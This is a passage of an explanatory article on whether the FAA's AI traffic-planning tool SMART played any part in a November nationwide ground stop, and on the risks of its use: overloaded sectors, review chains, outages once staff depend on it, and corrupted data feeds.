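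Blaming old equipment also suited the administration, which was asking Congress for another $30 billion to replace it. Larsen and André Carson, the senior Democrat on the aviation subcommittee, used the failure to argue against the administration in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Ranking Members Larsen, Carson Statement on Last Night’s Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). They wrote that it had spent only $1 billion of the $12.5 billion Congress had already approved, and had legally committed $4.3 billion. Both sides could be right here too, since the network may badly need replacing and the FAA may be unable to spend money on it much faster.

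Larsen and Carson also complained that the administration had taken hours to explain the stop. They expected Bedford to answer questions at a hearing in early December, and they planned to make the modernization program a priority for a new team of committee investigators.

### Could SMART have contributed?

Duffy said on the evening of the ground stop that there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected it, because SMART isn't connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the positions of aircraft near airports and between them. According to Ryan, the FAA likewise said later on its questions-and-answers page that the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

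This is strong evidence against the most alarming possibility, that SMART put false data on controllers' screens. Bad advice from SMART is also an unlikely cause, because it might send too many aircraft through one sector but wouldn't overload routers at every en route center in the country.

The suspicion rests mainly on timing. The previous nationwide ground stop was in January 2023, 1,402 days earlier. At that rate, the chance of one falling within any particular three-day period is about one in 470. But the FAA was also replacing radars, radios and telecom lines that year, so almost any failure would have come soon after some change to the system, and people were most likely to notice the change that involved AI.

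Duffy's reason leaves open the possibility that SMART added to the load on the network. Software can do this by receiving data, even if it never sends anything to a controller's screen. SMART draws on about 200 data streams, and the reported fault was overloaded equipment.

This probably isn't what happened. SMART already needed data from much of the country to predict traffic into Washington, so expanding it probably increased the advice it sent out more than the data it took in. The FAA could settle the question by publishing how much network traffic SMART generated before and after 10 November. Until investigators find the underlying cause, "very unlikely" is fairer than "no possible way."

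SMART could not have prevented the failure either, because it predicts congestion rather than router faults. If each of the 1.5 million passengers lost three hours, they lost 4.5 million hours, while SMART's 180 reroutes saved about 3,000 passenger-hours. Spending to prevent one such day could therefore benefit travelers far more than slightly improving a route around Washington.

### A forecast that overloads a sector

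Even if SMART had nothing to do with the ground stop, advice can do harm. Suppose a sector next to a storm can take 40 flights an hour. SMART forecasts 26, so specialists recommend sending another 12, for a total of 38. But airline dispatchers have noticed the same gap in the weather and filed eight more flights through it than SMART expected, so the sector gets 46 flights, six more than it can take.

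The usual result would be delays and a very busy hour for the sector's controllers. A collision would require something else to go wrong, such as a controller overlooking an aircraft or a pilot mishearing an instruction. SMART wouldn't cause that mistake directly, but overworked people make more mistakes. The October letter's signers raised this concern because the FAA is already short of controllers.

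The FAA's documented safeguards are the three offices that review each recommendation and the controllers who keep aircraft apart. Both provide real protection, though having three offices review a recommendation instead of one doesn't necessarily make the review three times as effective.

Suppose SMART makes two recommendations a day that would overload a sector, and three offices review them. If each office independently catches half of the bad ones, one in eight gets through, or one every four days. If all three look at the same wrong forecast and miss the same mistakes, half get through, or one every day. The difference depends on whether any of the offices has information that SMART lacks.

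TFMS, the system that FMDS will replace, makes its own traffic predictions, and the FAA has to keep it running during the changeover, so traffic managers have a second source for now. If TFMS predicted 34 flights where SMART predicted 26, a careful manager would ask why. The FAA doesn't mention such a comparison in its descriptions of the review chain, and managers won't be able to make one once the agency retires TFMS, unless FMDS includes a separate forecast. Keeping a simple second forecast would cost little compared with the rest of the contract.

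### An outage after staff depend on the software

If SMART had stopped working in its first week, traffic managers could have gone back to the tools they had used the week before. After several years, the loss would be harder to manage because staff might be out of practice and may have used better forecasts to plan with less room to spare.

In the earlier storm example, airspace that could take 60 flights an hour had 50 scheduled, and a storm that cut its capacity to 30 for two hours created a backlog of 40 flights. Suppose managers come to trust SMART enough to schedule 58 an hour. On ordinary days this is a clear improvement, because the same airspace handles more flights. But if SMART fails just before the storm and nobody adjusts the plan, the backlog reaches 56. After the storm, the airspace can handle only two extra flights an hour instead of ten, so the backlog would take 28 hours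 to disappear instead of four, unless traffic thinned out overnight or airlines canceled flights.

The November letter's signers therefore asked what backup measures would "ensure reliable ATC operations" if SMART had problems or stopped working. The FAA's documented plans for FMDS include two complete sites that can take over from each other. That protects against a fire or a computer failure at one site, but gives less protection against a failure of the network that supplies both sites with data, or against a fault in SMART's code, because both sites would presumably run the same version.

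The ground stop illustrated the network risk. When radar data became inconsistent on 13 November, any forecast based on that data could have become unreliable. Staff might then have lost SMART when they most needed help planning which flights should leave first.

The last safeguard is to stop or slow traffic, as the FAA did that afternoon. This doesn't require SMART and keeps the problem from growing while staff find out what is wrong, but it is very expensive. A better backup would be a set of modest traffic limits, prepared each morning, that en route centers could apply by phone if SMART failed. These limits would be less efficient than SMART's plan, but they could keep most flights moving.

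### Corrupted data

The January 2023 ground stop shows that a small amount of bad data can stop flights. The FAA's NOTAM system, which sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways, began to malfunction on a Tuesday afternoon. Technicians found the same corrupted file in the main system and its backup, according to AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights*. The FAA stopped departures early the next morning, and about 5,000 commercial flights ran late.

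The fault appeared to begin with a simple mistake during scheduled maintenance. An engineer "replaced one file with another" without realizing it, a senior official told Good Morning America. A backup can protect against broken equipment, but this one didn't help because it contained the same bad file.

Faulty data in SMART could be harder to notice than the NOTAM system's visible failure because the software might keep producing plausible forecasts. Suppose one airline's schedule feed is an hour off after the clocks change, and SMART moves 20 flights from the hour starting at four to the hour starting at five. The daily total would still be right, but managers would restrict traffic in the wrong hour.

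With 200 streams, small faults are likely to be common. If each stream has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error on a given day, and the errors are independent, at least one stream would be wrong on about 18 percent of days, or once every five or six days. Most such errors would do little harm because other data would outweigh them, but an error in controller staffing data, for example, could give a sector the wrong capacity for a whole shift.

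The separation between SMART and controllers' systems is the best documented safeguard. If it works as the FAA describes, corrupted data in SMART can't change an aircraft's position on a controller's display. It would also prevent someone who broke into SMART from sending instructions to pilots. The attacker might mislead the planners, but human reviewers would still have to accept the bad advice.

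The reviewers are less likely to catch a bad data stream than a foolish recommendation, because a recommendation based on wrong data can still look reasonable. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing streams. If an airline's schedule has a flight leaving at 5:00 but radar shows it already in the air at 4:15, one of them must be wrong. The October letter's signers asked how SMART performs with degraded data, and the FAA didn't answer in its November announcement. The agency could find out by replaying past days in a simulator, secretly changing one stream at a time, and recording how long the software or the staff take to detect the change.
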